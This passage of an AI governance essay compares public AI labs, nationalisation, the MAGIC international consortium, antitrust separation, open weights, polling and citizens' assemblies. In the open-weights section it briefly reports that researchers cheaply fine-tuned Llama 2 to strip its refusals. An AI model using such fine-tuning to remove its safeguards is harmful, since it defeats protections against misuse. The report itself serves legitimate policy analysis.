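Public AI means models or computing power that a public body builds and offers as a service. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took

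6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a third of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier. A small country can therefore build a useful model, but Apertus did not come near the frontier.

Money is the main obstacle to public AI. The National AI Research Resource would give American researchers computing power and data, and the CREATE AI Act of 2025 would make it permanent. A federal task force estimated that the Resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking more than eleven times that sum in one funding round. SB 53, California's disclosure law, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but legislators still have to fund it. In 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund to build a few very large computing centres with private partners.

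Public money can also end up with the leading firms. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warned in 2021 that the American research resource would probably rent much of its capacity from the big cloud companies. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to train scientific models on federal data, also relies on partnerships with AI companies. A public laboratory adds a developer without displacing the leading ones, but it is still worth having because it trains experts who are independent of Anthropic and OpenAI and could staff a regulator.

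Nationalisation would displace them. The American constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. For OpenAI alone, that might be $1.4 trillion, its reported valuation. A government can get much of the same control for less money. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of Claude, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

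That dispute counts against nationalisation. Anthropic could refuse because it was a private company with other customers, whereas the head of a state-owned laboratory who refused would probably lose the job. Voters can remove a president only at an election, and a president with sole control of the best models would be well placed to abuse them before then. Public ownership might not slow AI development either, because a government that feared China might go faster than investors would.

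Some people would rather have a leader that is neither a company nor a state. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI that is safe by design. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) reports that Bengio has asked employees of frontier companies to consider leaving, and calls for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A non-profit has no shareholders to hurry it, but it depends on donors and, as with a company, the public cannot remove its directors.

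### MAGIC: a worldwide halt with one exception

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that an international body should be the only institution allowed to build advanced AI. This is a difficult case for both sides of the dispute because it would stop the race, as supporters of a halt want, by creating the monopoly that their opponents fear.

The plan would work roughly as follows:

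1. Member states forbid training runs above a computing threshold, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations.
2. Cloud companies, which already record how much computing power their customers use, block larger runs. Member states check one another's enforcement.
3. Members track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stay outside or break the rules.
4. MAGIC's researchers start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe. Only then do they move slowly to more capable ones, and if they cannot prove a model safe they stop and wait.
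5. Members share the results, beginning with narrow scientific systems such as tools for medical research.

Under the plan, narrow AI outside the project could continue. But the threshold is low enough to forbid Apertus, so the plan would shut down most other public alternatives along with the private ones.

Miotti and Wasil promise in *Taking control* (2023) that MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, but they leave the judgement of what is safe to world leaders and AI experts. Hausenloy and colleagues explain how the project would select researchers but give no voting rule for member states and no way to dismiss a director. Such rules are easy to write. CERN, the European physics laboratory that they cite as a precedent, gives each member state one vote, sets contributions largely by national income, and lets its council dismiss the director-general.

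Secrecy is harder to reconcile with oversight. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments, have their private lives monitored, and face prison for revealing classified information. These measures make theft harder, but they would also frighten a scientist who wanted to report a hidden loyalty or a concealed failure. Few outsiders would be qualified to notice either, a problem Hadshar and Davidson also warned of in a single Western project. A dissatisfied member state could leave, but would lose its supply of chips.

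The paper acknowledges that several research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one, and it allows for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. If different countries hosted them, each would have some means of resisting a takeover by the others, but more sites would also give spies more opportunities.

Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to this. They imagine the United States and a few other countries imposing national moratoria, then combining these in a treaty, then founding the laboratory. If governments stopped after the national moratoria, there would be a halt but no public developer, while building the laboratory without agreeing on the moratorium would add another competitor to the race.

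Of these proposals, MAGIC deals best with the race but worst with how the people in charge could be removed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would concentrate less power. Companies would keep developing AI, and a network of government safety institutes would audit them and could pause work that was too risky. More people could then contradict the project's leaders, but the companies would still be competing.

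### Separating chips, clouds and models

Antimonopoly lawyers would limit how much of the industry one company may control. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Google operates in all four. Google and Amazon each own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that such investments committed the AI developers to spending much of the money on the investor's cloud services.

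A cloud company that also owns models has a reason to give rival developers worse terms. Structural separation removes that reason by barring companies from owning both businesses. A 1906 American law similarly barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced, because a railway that owned coal mines could deny wagons to rival mines. Narechania and Sitaraman also support milder rules, such as a duty to serve all customers on equal terms, and public options that compete with private suppliers.

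AI Now's *Artificial Power* (2025) is more distrustful. It treats the industry's power over workers, customers and governments as the main problem, and calls for policy that doesn't rely on any company's assurances. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) makes a related complaint, that users cannot take the history they have built up with one company's model to a competitor. It adds that the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and sets the rules. That describes Google well but Anthropic less so, since it rents much of its computing power.

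Courts have been slow to order separation. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. Four years later it asked the judge to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic, but it dropped that request in March 2025, and in September 2025 the judge declined to break the company up. If Congress passed a statute requiring separation, it could take effect faster than a lawsuit.

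Separating cloud companies from model developers could slow AI development or speed it up. A developer without a rich cloud company behind it would have to raise money elsewhere, which might slow it down. But equal access to chips would let more developers compete, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model each extra team tends to make disaster more likely. Separation would also make a speed limit easier to enforce, because a cloud company with no stake in a developer has less reason to hide that developer's training runs from a regulator.

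### Open weights and resilience

A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up all control over it. The best-known argument that this is safer than it looks comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and they contrast two ways of handling its dangers. Nonproliferation restricts powerful models to a few organisations through licences, export controls or limits on publishing parameters. Resilience means strengthening society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

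Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation concentrates power, because it works only if there are few developers to police. Everyone then depends on the same few models, and a flaw in one of them spreads to every product built on it. They also expect the restrictions to fail eventually, as training gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, leaving a society that has had little practice in defending itself. They would rather put defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters that catch fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them.

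The events of July 2026 support part of this. Keeping OpenAI's models closed did not protect Hugging Face. But the attack took days, which fits poorly with a forecast of decades to adapt. Resilience also has the same weakness as Buterin's defensive approach, since it looks more promising against hackers than against pathogens.

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them. An open model's publisher could not have obeyed an order like the Commerce Department's to Anthropic in June 2026, because the copies are on other people's machines. Safeguards are also easy to remove. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model on one graphics chip for less than $200. The retrained model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in one test.

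In a 2024 paper, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied that critics should measure marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with closed models and the internet. Open models trail the leading closed models by months, so defenders have often had a stronger model first. That may make the added risk from hacking small. The added risk is larger for biological weapons, because much of the protection comes from a closed model's refusals and usage records, which an open release removes. A sensible compromise is to publish a model after defenders have had something as good for several months, unless tests show that the model gives real help to someone making a pathogen.

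Open weights also depend on someone paying to train a model and then giving it away. Chinese startups made most of the best open models, according to Olson, and American supporters such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have commercial reasons for their support. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was once the leading American publisher of open models, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Open publication weakens the leading developers' hold on customers, but whoever can afford the next frontier model still decides whether to build it.

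### What Americans tell pollsters

None of these designs involves asking the public how fast AI should develop, but pollsters have asked. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026.

| Pollster and date | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence" is moving too quickly, too slowly or about right | 59% too quickly |
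| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down work on powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or go faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |
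| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% too quickly |

In all four polls that gave figures by party, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. Most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast in three of them, but in the CBS poll only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down.

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were only about a week apart, but 55% chose stopping or slowing in the CBS poll and 77% in the Quinnipiac poll. Their margins of error, 2.5 and 3.5 points, are far too small to explain the 22-point gap. Quinnipiac's question gave a reason for the delay and implied it would be temporary, which probably made it easier to accept. A *Wall Street Journal* poll that Austin cites found 63% in favour of a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow for safeguards. Because the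 question covered both, someone who objected only to a nearby data centre could have said yes.

Many people also distrust the alternatives. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in spring 2025, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI well, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These surveys predate the July break-in, but they suggest that a nationalised laboratory would not start with much more public trust than Anthropic has.

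Polls can refute the claim that only a few worried insiders want AI to slow down, and they can justify putting a slowdown on a legislature's agenda. But none of the five questions mentioned China, lost medical benefits or who would enforce the rule, so a legislator cannot use the answers to choose between a 14-day wait and a nine-month one. Polls give only broad indications of how people might judge particular proposals, as Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. Even a large majority cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, and support for a proposal does not show how much people care about it. In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a group that the politician Alex Bores founded, voters of both parties wanted the public rather than billionaires to decide AI's future, but they ranked AI last of 13 issues, according to Gold (2026), in *The public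 wants a say in AI development*.

### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

A citizens' assembly is meant to show what people would think if they had time to study an issue. Organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population, and the members hear experts, debate and make recommendations. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has long promoted such assemblies, and *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) recommends them for AI.

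In September 2026, Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, applied the idea to the speed of development in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026). They call for an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They think companies and countries are in a stag hunt (Katzke and Futerman's "trust dilemma"), in which each side races only because it fears the others will. To stop racing, the sides need assurance, which requires verification and a witness they all believe. The assembly would be that witness, since evaluators hired by Anthropic could hardly reassure OpenAI, let alone Beijing.

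The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will hold back. Suppose a company will hold back only if it sees at least a 40% chance that all its rivals will too. With one rival, it needs only 40% confidence in that rival. With four rivals who decide independently, it needs about 80% confidence in each, since 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. If all of them made a public commitment to the same body, that could raise all of those probabilities at once. But the members of an assembly cannot see what runs in a data centre, so they would still depend on inspectors.

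Landemore described a more detailed plan a month earlier. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages for writing a global constitution for AI:

1. Within months, chatbots ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should and should not do, and models draft a text from the answers.
2. People from many countries debate the draft online, with AI systems as moderators.
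3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global assembly, which the United Nations would convene and which could change or replace the draft.

The first stage conflicts with the independence Landemore demanded in September, because it would run on the products of OpenAI, Google and Meta. She concedes that these companies' users are not representative and that models tend to flatten moral differences between societies. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation with AI. Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 programme for collecting public input, which paid for ten prototypes, and says it never came close to what the company's reach could support.

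A global assembly also has selection problems. If its 100 members mirrored the world's population, about 17 would be Chinese, 18 Indian and 4 American. The American government would be unlikely to accept the assembly's verdict on American companies. Chinese members could speak freely only if their government let them.

Landemore compares her constitution's binding force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. She would add practical penalties, such as exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable deals on chips. These pressures could influence a government over decades, but they would have little effect on a company deciding whether to train a model next month.

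Some advocates want citizens' assemblies to have authority as well as influence. One Project's *How to Make AI* would let them set binding goals and limits, and points to Ireland, where assemblies broke long deadlocks over same-sex marriage and abortion. But Ireland's assemblies only made recommendations. Parliament put the questions to referendums, and voters decided. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a 150-member climate convention's proposals unfiltered, but the government then weakened or dropped many of them.

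*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a standing council of 100 members, serving two-year terms, to choose the written principles that guide AI models. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a permanent global assembly that was starting with climate policy. The Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make such assemblies part of the UN's talks on AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object to this emphasis on assemblies. They would study the lasting publics through which people act together, rather than groups that meet briefly. Once an assembly has reported and disbanded, other people have to keep pressing for its conclusions.

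People drawn by lot can hold real power. In 2018 Michigan voters passed an amendment creating a commission of ordinary citizens, chosen partly at random, with the final say over electoral districts. Bagenstos, who helped to draft the amendment, judges the commission's first round of work an overall success in *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?* (2026), with maps that treated the parties very fairly. But a federal court struck down several Detroit-area districts as racial gerrymanders. The commission's voting-rights experts had wrongly told it to keep the Black share of the voting-age population between 35 and 45%. The members followed this advice against their own judgement and despite protests from Detroit residents. The amendment had strictly excluded political insiders but put no comparable limits on experts.

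An AI assembly would be more exposed to this failure, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies or have close ties to them. It should at least choose its own advisers and hear experts who disagree. It should also avoid questions that depend mainly on technical diagnosis. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are best at judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear for those values, and badly suited to urgent incidents.

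That points to a more modest design for binding companies. A legislature could require a waiting period between generations of models, let a national assembly set its length within a fixed range, and have a regulator enforce it. The assembly's decision would then have the force of ordinary law, as the Michigan commission's maps do, and voters could still remove the legislators who gave the assembly that power. The waiting period would bind companies in only one country, and China would have no reason to follow it.
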